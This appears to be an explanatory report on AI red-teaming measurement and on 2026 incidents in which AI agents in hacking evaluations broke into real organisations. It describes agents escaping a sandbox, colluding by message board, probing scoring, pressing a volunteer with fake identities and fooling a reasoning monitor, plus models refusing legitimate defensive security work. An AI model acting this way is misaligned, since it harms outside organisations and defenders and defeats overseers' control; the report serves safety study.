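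Chouldechova and colleagues concluded that two success rates can be meaningfully compared only if they estimate quantities worth comparing and the tests measure those quantities accurately. They found that a published comparison of two attacks on Meta's Llama 2 had measured success differently for each. The 89% success rate for one attack came from generating 392 answers to each request and picking the most promising, while the 31% for the other came from one answer per request. Even an attack with a 1% chance of success per try would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries.

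The team tested what the extra tries had contributed by putting 100 harmful requests to two sizes of Llama 2. For each request, they generated 49 answers with each of 49 combinations of settings that control how varied the answers are. The success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% except at the most random settings. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 rose much more as the answers became more varied. More variety made some requests less likely to succeed, but it raised others from almost no chance per try to a small one, which becomes a large chance over 49 tries.

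Simple repetition can therefore seem as effective as a sophisticated attack. The team put the 160 requests to the smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, with no jailbreak, and got at least one success on 83% of them. The earlier study had reported 31% for a single answer and 88% for its best jailbreak, which also had about 50 tries. The two studies' judges were not identical, so the 83% and 88% aren't directly comparable, but a new attack should at least beat plain repetition with the same number of tries. Nguyen and colleagues repeated unchanged requests 100 times and got a success rate of 100% by keyword matching and 50% by their stricter judge.

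Trying several versions of one attack has a similar effect. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026), the best single version worked on 69% of requests to a small open model, and at least one of the three versions tried worked on 88% of them.

More tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags 2% of its answers, close to the rate FAR.AI measured for its own judge. If each request is tried ten times and a single flag counts as a success, about 18% of requests will appear to have succeeded. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes a case in which the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after a correction for wrongly flagged answers. The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers to each request instead of stopping at the first.

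### Eight judges and the same answers

Many red-teaming papers don't define harm. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers, 66 of which reported attack success rates. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the decision to the model that judged the answers.

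To find out whether this matters, the team put 520 harmful requests to two small Meta models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, using two attacks. They then had eight automatic judges mark the same 2,080 answers. One author also marked the 1,040 answers to the weaker attack by hand, following a written guideline. These are some of the success rates for that attack:

| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
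| One author, by hand | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| List of refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% |
| Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier | 6.7% | 5.8% |
| Classifier from the HarmBench benchmark | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 3.5% | 7.7% |
| GPT-4o, answering yes or no by stated criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% |

Llama 3 appears to be the safer model when scored with the HarmBench classifier, but the less safe one when scored with OpenAI's tool. The hand labels show little difference between the two models. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 hand-labeled successes on Llama 3, mostly fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI's tool flagged 34 Llama 3 answers that weren't labeled as successes by hand, and 32 of those appeared to be refusals. The tool evaluates only the answer, so it can flag a refusal that mentions a bomb.

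Some disagreements between judges came from different ideas of harm, not mistakes. When asked for fake news, Llama 3 wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Two judges flagged it for violence, while two others treated it as parody. In another case, a model agreed to explain how to make a bomb and then gave a recipe for sauce. The author marked that as a failed attack, but a judge that only checks for refusals could count it as a success.

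The author's guideline also set different standards for different harms. For weapons and hacking, an answer with steps towards the goal counted as a success even if the steps wouldn't fully work. For fake news, the answer had to be capable of causing harm. These standards are reasonable, but another careful person might choose different ones, and Wan and colleagues had only one person label the answers.

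The scoring threshold can matter as much as the judge. When GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5, the success rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 or more counted as successes, and 1.3% if only 5s did.

The other attack, which alters the model itself to suppress refusals, worked better by 58 to 91 percentage points according to all eight judges. A team can safely report a difference that large whichever judge it uses, but a three-point difference could depend on the choice of judge.

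A judge can be equally accurate on two models and still make one look easier to attack. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half the attacks succeed on each model and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. On one model, it catches 76% of the successes and wrongly counts 16% of the failures as successes, so the reported success rate is 46%. On the other, it catches 90% of the successes and miscounts 30% of the failures, so the reported rate is 60%. They also cite a real case in which changing the judge reversed the ranking. The success rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a judge built on ChatGPT.

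General chat models can be especially erratic judges. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested three on 596 human-labelled answers, and they caught 6% to 65% of the harmful ones. A classifier trained for the task caught 97.4%, but about one in six of its flags was wrong. Adding harmless framing around a harmful answer changed the chat models' verdicts in 57% to 100% of cases, and often a single sentence of refusal at the start was enough. These judges could therefore rate a model as much safer than it is if it apologises before complying.

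### How instructions steer the testers

Two teams that use the same judge and number of tries can still get different results if they give their testers different instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. The instructions ranged from a single line to more than 500 words. Some listed and defined categories of harm, while others did not specify what counted as harmful.

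The team then ran an experiment with AI attackers in place of human testers. They took five sets of instructions from real exercises, including the one Anthropic had given its crowdworkers in 2022, and had a model rewrite each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which produced 45 sets. For physical harm, for example, the broadest version named only physical harm, the next named loss of life, and the most specific added instructions for making a particular poison. An AI attacker wrote 100 attacks from each of the 45 sets and tried them on five open-weight models, which gave 20,812 usable results. The same model judged them all.

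More specific instructions didn't consistently raise the success rate. For psychological harm, the rate was 20.7% with the broadest instructions, 16.0% at the middle level and 22.7% with the most specific. For physical harm, it fell from 14.6% to 12.5%. The rate fell most for GLM-5.2, the largest of the five models, from 13.9% to about 5% once the instructions named loss of life. Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming a severe harm triggers refusals that a vaguer attack avoids.

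Instructions with examples led to more successes than those without (21.7% against 14.4%), while instructions that defined harm led to fewer than those that didn't (15.1% against 18.7%). Short and long instructions led to more successes than medium-length ones.

The evidence on examples and definitions is weak. Only two of the five original sets contained examples and only two contained definitions, so another feature of those sets could have caused the difference. When the team repeated the experiment with a stronger attacker, both effects passed the main significance test only after the team stopped adjusting for other differences between the original sets. The results on kinds of harm and level of detail are more reliable because the team varied those deliberately.

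The study also estimates that changing the kind of harm typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, almost as much as changing the target model, at 1.31. The two figures were close because the five open models tested had fairly similar defences. When the team added a leading commercial model, the typical shift between targets rose to about 5.7.

A higher success rate may also mean that the testers asked for something milder. One attack meant to draw out copyrighted text was only a request for a short poem about a hacker stealing source code. If a team rewrites its instructions and its success rate rises, it should check what its testers are now asking for.

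The experiment involved no people, and people may respond to wording differently and also react to pay, boredom and distress. It still gives a good reason to treat instructions as part of the method. If testers never look for a kind of harm, their failure to find it is not evidence that the model is safe in that respect.

### Whether jailbreaks make answers worse

Jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse, as two of them did with Claude Opus 4. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, named this loss and defined it as a share of the model's normal accuracy:

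**jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) ÷ normal accuracy**

If a model normally answers 80% of questions correctly but only 60% after a jailbreak, the jailbreak tax is 25%, which is the relative drop in accuracy. The accuracy after the jailbreak includes only the questions the model answers, so a refusal doesn't count as a wrong answer.

Bomb instructions are hard to grade, so the team made models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They instructed or trained three sizes of Llama 3.1 to refuse maths or biology questions, then tried up to eight jailbreaks on each. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school maths problems to mention bombs or drugs, which the model refused because of its safety training. They compared its jailbroken answers with its answers to similar problems about things like unicorns, in case the odd wording alone caused mistakes.

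Some jailbreaks cut accuracy in maths by as much as 92%, and the largest loss for Claude was 26%. Others had almost no effect on accuracy. Jailbreaks with similar success rates often reduced accuracy by very different amounts, and the larger Llama models generally lost as much as the smaller ones.

A year later, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, found that more capable models lost much less accuracy when jailbroken. The researchers tested 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red teamers, on five Claude models, using five sets of harmless biology questions. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking the questions and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% at its highest reasoning setting.

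The two studies disagree about whether the jailbreak tax is smaller for more capable models, but they tested different attacks. In the 2025 study, the largest losses came from methods in which another model rewrites the request, and the rewriting may distort the question. The 2026 study left those methods out and used fixed templates. Nineteen of its 28 jailbreaks encoded the request, and more capable models are better at decoding, which helps explain why the loss shrank as capability increased.

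Both studies found jailbreaks that barely reduced accuracy. An attacker who can check the answers will prefer those, and so can lose less accuracy than the average. The strongest attack that Zhu and colleagues tried reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%. It also got 92% to 100% of a set of harmful biology prompts past Anthropic's classifiers, depending on the model.

A strong model can also be more useful to an attacker than a weaker one, even after a jailbreak has reduced its capabilities. Opus 4.6 averaged 87.3% on graduate-level science questions when jailbroken, compared with 74.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak.

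The loss was larger on some complicated tasks. Jailbreaks cut Opus 4.6's average score on multi-step gene-cloning questions from 97.0% to 73.2%. In a preliminary test of agents doing biology research, nine jailbreaks reduced the average score by 40%. The team had adapted those jailbreaks from ones written for single questions, so a jailbreak designed for agents might reduce the score less.

The 2026 study covers only one company's models and uses harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous ones. Most of its 28 jailbreaks can't get past Anthropic's current classifiers. Even so, its results support the advice not to count on jailbreaks spoiling a model's answers as protection. A red team still has to check whether the answers it gets are useful.

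### What a report should disclose

For the invented test of 100 requests, a report could give the success rate and the conditions behind it in a few lines:

| Item | Example of what to state |
|---|---|
| System and date | Exact model version and settings, tested November 3–5, 2026 |
| Guardrails | Safety training and output filter on, account monitoring off |
| Task | 100 requests about chemical weapons, with the testers' instructions attached |
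| Tries | One answer to each request |
| Definition of success | Correct help that a person could use, not just a failure to refuse |
| Judge | Two chemists working separately, with a third to settle disagreements |
| Result | 6 successes in 100, or 6% (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 12.5%) |

The confidence interval accounts only for chance in which requests the team picked. It doesn't account for a biased judge or badly chosen requests, and testing thousands more requests wouldn't fix either problem.

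If the judge is a model, the report should also give the judge's version, its prompt and the score that counts as a success. The team should check a sample by hand and report, for each system, how many successes the judge missed and how many failures it counted as successes. Wan and colleagues suggest using more than one judge when comparing models or attacks. Nguyen and colleagues recommend allowing each model or attack the same number of answers.

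Publishing some details of a red-teaming exercise could help an attacker. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a team unable to publish its instructions should describe their main features, such as their length, the harms they list and whether they include examples. A team can also report the number of tries and the judge's error rates without revealing any jailbreaks.

Chouldechova and colleagues warn that researchers often can't correct a misleading comparison because the original team didn't record enough detail. A team that has to delete dangerous answers can still record whether each try succeeded under each definition of success. Others could then calculate the one-try and ten-try success rates without seeing the answers.

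## The 2026 tests that broke into real companies

Testing an agent can harm people outside the test. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that a model had broken into a real organisation's computers during a hacking test. AISI reported that agents in one of its tests had tried to trick real software developers.

In the largest case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets shared by developers. Most of the details come from a technical report OpenAI published afterwards.

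### Why the classifiers were off

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent receives software with a particular flaw and has to build a working attack. The agent proves that the attack works by retrieving a hidden piece of text, called a flag. OpenAI runs such tests before releasing a model to find out how good it is at hacking and what guardrails it needs.

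OpenAI's products have classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests. OpenAI ran the test without them because they would have heavily affected the score. The agents also ran without the instructions that OpenAI's products give a model, and without "auto-review", in which a second model checks risky actions. The main protection for outsiders was a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep a test from touching real systems.

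The two models that took part in the attack were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, and a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. The research model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

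### The warnings OpenAI missed

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents reached the internet, and around then an internal team saw some of the forbidden access | Its report describes no response |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| July 5 | Staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service | Took the service offline, made repairs and resumed hacking tests on July 7 |
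| July 8 | Agents reached the internet again | Didn't notice |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Didn't notice |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced a break-in | Asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool raised an alert about activity inside OpenAI | Stopped the ExploitGym runs |
| July 20 | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Told Hugging Face, then the public on July 21 |

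OpenAI should have stopped the test after the June alert. The staff who investigated it could already see that agents were using an internal service to leave each other messages and reach other parts of the network, which the sandbox was supposed to prevent. The July 5 evidence was stronger, but OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and continued the test. Less than two days after the repaired service came back, agents used it to reach the internet again.

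OpenAI says the leaders who handle incidents didn't grasp at the time how significant the messages were. It accepts that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response.

OpenAI discovered that its own models were responsible nine days after the first break-in at Hugging Face. Hugging Face had no obvious reason to suspect a safety test. It had contacted the FBI before OpenAI's discovery, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

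### What the agents reached

The agents got out of the sandbox and used credentials (passwords and access keys) that people had left exposed on the internet. They then ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials for its production systems. They also took some private data, including a 731-megabyte file of test material from one user's account. The Decoder reports that the agents took about 17,600 actions over two and a half days, or roughly five a minute.

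In a separate episode on July 19, agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems. These included credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool, so the agents had access to part of the system meant to detect them. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data.

### Why the agents went so far

The agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to. OpenAI gives several causes, the first being that some tasks may have had no solution. The 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no model had solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved.

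The agents also had a long time to look for alternatives. OpenAI let some of its models reason for far longer than its products allow, to measure the most they could do. The longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to join the other agents' discussions.

Training had also rewarded this kind of probing. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI's later review found that such probing became more common during a training run that helped produce the research model.

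METR found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Tens of thousands of agents were running, so most never took part. Of the agents that had been exchanging messages for several hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined. In their written reasoning, they recognised that the attack was outside their task, but they joined anyway, apparently because they expected it to help the group.

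OpenAI says the agents were trying to find the solutions online, but METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. METR's reason is that the agents had already found a way to work out the flags within hours of setting up their main message board. They hadn't submitted the flags because they expected an automatic check on how they had obtained them.

OpenAI wasn't running that check. According to METR, the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the flags, so the attack gained them nothing. Without the check, ExploitGym could also have greatly overstated the models' hacking ability, because OpenAI's scoring didn't distinguish solved tasks from stolen answers.

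METR's investigators read agents' reasoning that OpenAI hasn't published, but OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and say they can't rule out that it misled them.

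The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for a partial review of one incident. That computing was worth about three and a half times the labour cost of Ofcom's whole fictional exercise.

### Whether the normal guardrails would have worked

After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and tools from Codex, its coding product, could cut such attacks to less than 1% of the baseline rate. OpenAI reports a similar drop with the setup used in ChatGPT.

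That is a very large effect, but OpenAI doesn't publish the baseline rate, the number of runs or the name of the model it tested. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on July 20 and had shut down the research model by July 25, so the experiments probably didn't include the model behind most of the attack. OpenAI also changed the instructions and the tools together, so it's impossible to tell how much each contributed.

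Earlier evidence also suggests caution. In OpenAI's simulated offices, a written policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's failures by more than half, which is useful but far short of a hundredfold reduction.

Even a hundredfold drop in the attack rate may not be enough at this scale. If 7% of agents would attack an outside system with only basic instructions, such a drop would still leave 7 attackers in every 10,000 agents. A single agent found the Hugging Face credentials and posted them for the rest, so cutting the number of attackers by 99% doesn't necessarily cut the chance of a break-in by 99%. But most of the 700 agents joined an attack that others had started, so stopping the first few might have prevented nearly all of it. An experiment would need to run many agents together to measure this.

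OpenAI also ran its auto-review system on records of the attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested, which is reasonable evidence that the system could have detected the attack. But staff had already received alerts in June and early July and let the testing continue, so detection would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

The experiments do support the narrower conclusion that OpenAI had a good reason to turn off the classifiers, which would have blocked the hacking it wanted to measure, but much less reason to leave out instructions to stay within the task or a system that blocks actions against outsiders.

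### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. On July 23, it began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. It stopped all its hacking tests that day, and by the next day it had identified three incidents involving six runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes them.

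All three took place in tests built by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models' hacking abilities. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but Irregular's environment was connected to the internet by mistake. The classifiers were off, as in OpenAI's test, but Claude's safety training was still in place.

| Model | What it did | What it did when the target looked real |
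|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Broke into a company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of data | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then used a security company's credentials | Considered that the internet might be real, then decided it was simulated |
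| Internal research model (one run) | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company | Eventually stopped |

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that rate doesn't measure the chance that a hacking test will go wrong. The review included many runs in which Claude may never have had a connection, and it missed a set of runs in which Claude did. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in the missed runs. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no further incidents as serious. The total is now four incidents across seven runs.

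The two organisations that Anthropic first managed to contact hadn't noticed the break-ins. Without the search, they might never have known.

In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's values, because Claude seemed to believe everything was simulated. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in a later assessment. It now says the models pursued the task recklessly and showed "biased reasoning", meaning that they interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue.

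The best evidence comes from Mythos 5, which could recognise a real system when it had no attack in progress. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run separately, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly treated only about 1% as real.

Anthropic also replayed parts of the run with changes. Stronger hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to say so, but didn't significantly change what it did. An explicit statement that a server was on the public internet always stopped it from uploading the malicious software by the original route.

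Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when it was reminded which systems it could attack immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. In July, Anthropic had suggested that clear limits in the prompt would probably have prevented the incidents. These results make that less convincing for runs of 10 hours or more, unless something keeps repeating the limits.

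In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, which is still too often. The newer models acted only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true this time, so their rate in a real network could be higher or lower.

### The same mistake at Meta, Google and OpenAI

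On August 5, Meta said that one of its models had broken into another organisation during a test run by Irregular. Meta blamed a misconfiguration that gave the model internet access, according to Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026). In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and, citing an unnamed source, reported that it had changed the other company's internal systems. Meta disclosed much less than OpenAI or Anthropic did, so outsiders can't tell whether its model recognised the target as real.

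Google confirmed on September 18 that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, again in a test run by Irregular. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini used basic techniques and stopped once it recognised that the companies were real. Irregular says it told the affected developers in late July, roughly seven weeks before the public learned about Google's case.

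OpenAI also had an incident at Irregular, separate from the one involving Hugging Face. Its models broke into a real website that had the same name as a fictional company in the test, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

These cases are weaker evidence of a general tendency than the same number of unrelated cases would be, because they share one testing company and the same kind of mistake. They also show how a shared supplier can spread a fault across the industry. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, which left them with different expectations. Irregular says it has fixed all the known problems.

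### Escaped, misconfigured and deliberately open

AISI's incident had a different cause. Its testers had deliberately left the internet connection on so that agents could download tools and work under realistic conditions. They had also turned off the developers' classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations.

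In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press a volunteer to approve it. The volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused real harm, but it says several cases came close to causing it and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. This implies that Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). In some runs, faulty instructions made the task look impossible within the rules, but agents sometimes broke the rules even when they had what they needed to solve it properly.

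| Test | How the agents reached the internet | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ExploitGym | Escaped from the sandbox | Broke into Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI, at Irregular | A connection left open by mistake | Broke into several organisations |
| AISI | A connection left open on purpose | Tried to deceive developers and plant code |

The two kinds of failure need different fixes. A tester can catch an open connection before a run by trying to reach an outside website from inside the sandbox. That check would probably have prevented the incidents at Irregular at almost no cost. It wouldn't have helped OpenAI, whose sandbox had no direct connection until the agents found previously unknown flaws in the software around it. Containing a model that can find such flaws requires several independent barriers, on the assumption that at least one will fail.

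Escaping a test environment is stronger evidence of a model's abilities than using an internet connection that was already open. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), OpenAI's models needed an unknown flaw to get online, whereas Anthropic's did not. But how a model got online is weak evidence of whether it will respect limits. Opus 4.7 needed only basic techniques to break into a company it knew was real, and the open connection did not make the break-in less harmful to the company.

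### Whether to test with fewer guardrails

The case for reduced-safeguard tests is still strong. A developer that tests only the finished product doesn't know what the model could do if a classifier failed or someone stole the model. Anthropic's classifiers stopped most of the attacks that worked on Claude without them, so a test of only the protected version would have missed most of the danger. Testers also need results from the unprotected model to judge whether a guardrail is worth its cost.

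The main objection to these tests is that outsiders bear much of the risk. Hugging Face hadn't agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, and neither had the companies that Claude and Gemini broke into. Red teaming is legitimate because the owner of the system has authorised the attack, and an agent that moves on to somebody else's system doesn't have that permission there.

The risk also grows as models improve, so the models that most need testing without guardrails are the most dangerous to test that way. AISI says it had judged open internet access an acceptable trade-off with earlier models, but didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough.

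Testers can turn off a classifier that refuses to help with hacking and still block connections to any computer outside the exercise. They can also keep a monitor that stops the run when an agent looks for a way out. The block and the monitor may make a test slightly less realistic, but a model can attack a practice server without access to Hugging Face.

Checking that each task can be solved within the rules would also help, and AISI is adding such checks. Removing an impossible task loses no information about a model's skill and takes away a strong incentive to cheat. These checks take time, which is a problem for outside testers who sometimes get less than a week with a model.

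### Isolation, monitoring and shutdowns

OpenAI's test environment no longer includes the internal service that its agents had exploited. The company now requires high-risk code to run in stronger sandboxes, with two separate layers of network controls. Agents in these tests can't connect to the internet, directly or through another system, although some may use stored copies of web pages. AISI now requires testers to justify any internet access and is building monitors that can block an action during a test. Anthropic has set requirements that outside companies must meet before testing an unreleased model without its hacking safeguards.

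OpenAI has also expanded its monitoring of models' written reasoning and actions during training and testing. The system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are supposed to pause the work. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

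Even a one-hour delay in shutting down a test can be too long. On July 11, agents posted Hugging Face's production credentials to their message board 26 minutes after first obtaining data from one of its servers. A shutdown an hour after they obtained that data would have been too late to prevent the posting, but it could have stopped most of what followed, since the agents took nearly 13 hours after first running code there to gain control of large parts of the system. OpenAI said it was building tools to halt every run of a particular test at once and to end a test automatically if nobody answers an alert.

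The agents had been misbehaving since July 25, but AISI didn't know until an alert on July 28 because it had no monitor designed to watch the test in real time. It then stopped every run and isolated the machines within about an hour.

Monitors that read a model's reasoning can also fail. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the three main incidents, they missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model's repeated claim that everything was simulated misled the monitor too. Classifiers that look for hacking would have blocked all three. Developers therefore need monitors that check which computers an agent is contacting, regardless of how the agent explains its actions.

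Willison quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who doubts that better sandboxes are enough. OpenAI's agents influenced each other through a shared service. Green points out that personal agents could do the same through shared documents or email, and a company can't put everyone's email in a sandbox.

### Pauses and inquiries

OpenAI had already paused internal access to a long-running model before it publicly disclosed the attack. According to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), dated July 20, it did so after seeing failures that its existing tests hadn't caught. It restored limited access after adding new tests and monitoring.

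A larger pause followed in August, when OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release and put its largest planned training run on hold, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI attributed the pause to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that its coming Astra model might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability defined in the company's safety rules.

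These measures take time and money. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes a substantial safety overhead from the new controls, which apply to both training and testing. Ofcom could treat computing as a minor expense in a chatbot exercise, but a developer testing agents like these must now also pay for containment and constant monitoring.

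Politicians have begun to ask who approves such tests. In August, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter questioning Meta about its sandboxing, its detection of unusual activity and its process for authorising weaker guardrails. The authorisation process matters for every developer, because if one team designs a test, turns off the guardrails and decides whether an alert is serious, nobody independent can stop the test.

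Outside researchers are also examining the incidents. Anthropic signed an agreement giving METR an initial eight weeks, access to transcripts from outside the incident dates, and permission to interview staff about confidential matters. This is a much better arrangement than six days at OpenAI with dates the company chose. AISI said it also planned to have METR review its incident.

Official testers haven't gained the same access to new models. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. AISI had found more unauthorised actions by the previous Mythos model than by any other model it had tested, so an independent test of the new version would have been especially useful.

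## When guardrails stop defenders and outside testers

Hugging Face wanted AI models to help analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions taken by OpenAI's agents when they broke into its systems in July 2026. Staff first tried leading models through commercial services, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Their requests contained large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' guardrails blocked them. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, reports that Hugging Face had tried a model from a leading American developer, which it didn't name.

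Staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on Hugging Face's own servers. It helped them reconstruct the attack, identify the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days, but doesn't say how long the refusals delayed the work. In this incident, classifiers hindered the investigation but did nothing to stop the attack, because OpenAI had switched off its own classifiers for its test.

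Running the model in-house also kept the log private. The log referred to credentials for Hugging Face's systems, and a hosted model's provider would have received the whole log. Z.ai, the model's developer, received none of it, because a downloaded model can run without sending data back to its developer.

Hugging Face's business is hosting open models, so few other companies could have switched as quickly. It advises others to prepare before an incident by choosing and checking a model they can run themselves. It also wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini more bluntly that defenders can't have tools refuse to examine malicious code, or have their accounts flagged, in the middle of an attack. Delangue has a commercial interest in open models, but the complaint is common among security workers.

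### Why a filter can't recognise a defender

An investigator who pastes malicious code into a chatbot and asks how it works may send exactly the same text as a criminal who wants to reuse the code. They differ in who they are and whose systems they are working on, and a filter that processes only the text can't check either.

Defenders also need to write attacks. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, says in a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), that it is almost impossible to confirm a flaw is dangerous without trying to exploit it. Defenders can then use the same attack to check whether the repair works.

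*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse defensive security work. Its 2,390 requests came from an American competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers, so every request had a legitimate purpose. The study tested three models from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the requests, GPT-4o refused 10.2% and Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%. These figures count vague answers as refusals.

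The models refused 43.8% of requests to help secure a system and 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software, but no requests to analyse logs. Hugging Face also asked for log analysis, but its log was full of attack commands.

Requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, against 11.2% for the rest. The team's further analysis suggests that refusals depended on more than keywords. A measure of each request's overall meaning predicted refusals well, while attack vocabulary and claims of authorisation together predicted them only slightly better than chance. Defenders therefore can't rely on leaving out a few suspicious words to avoid refusals.

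Telling the model that the work was authorised seemed to make it more likely to refuse. The refusal rate was 21.8% for requests with such a statement and 11.6% for those without. When the researchers removed the statement, the rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. They also report a 50% refusal rate for requests with both attack vocabulary and a claim of authorisation, but judging from their percentages, there were only about ten of these, so that figure is very weak evidence.

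A user's claim to be authorised is weak evidence, because a criminal can type it too. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, proposes basing authorisation on a signal from the system, not only on text in the prompt. A provider could verify a customer's identity, then attach the permission to the account.

### Cisco Talos's "safety penalty"

In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026), who works for Cisco's security research group Talos, uses these complaints to argue for relying less on hosted models. The title refers to the time defenders lose when guardrails meant for the general public block legitimate security work. After a refusal, an analyst has to do the job by hand, while an attacker can choose an open-weight model that doesn't refuse.

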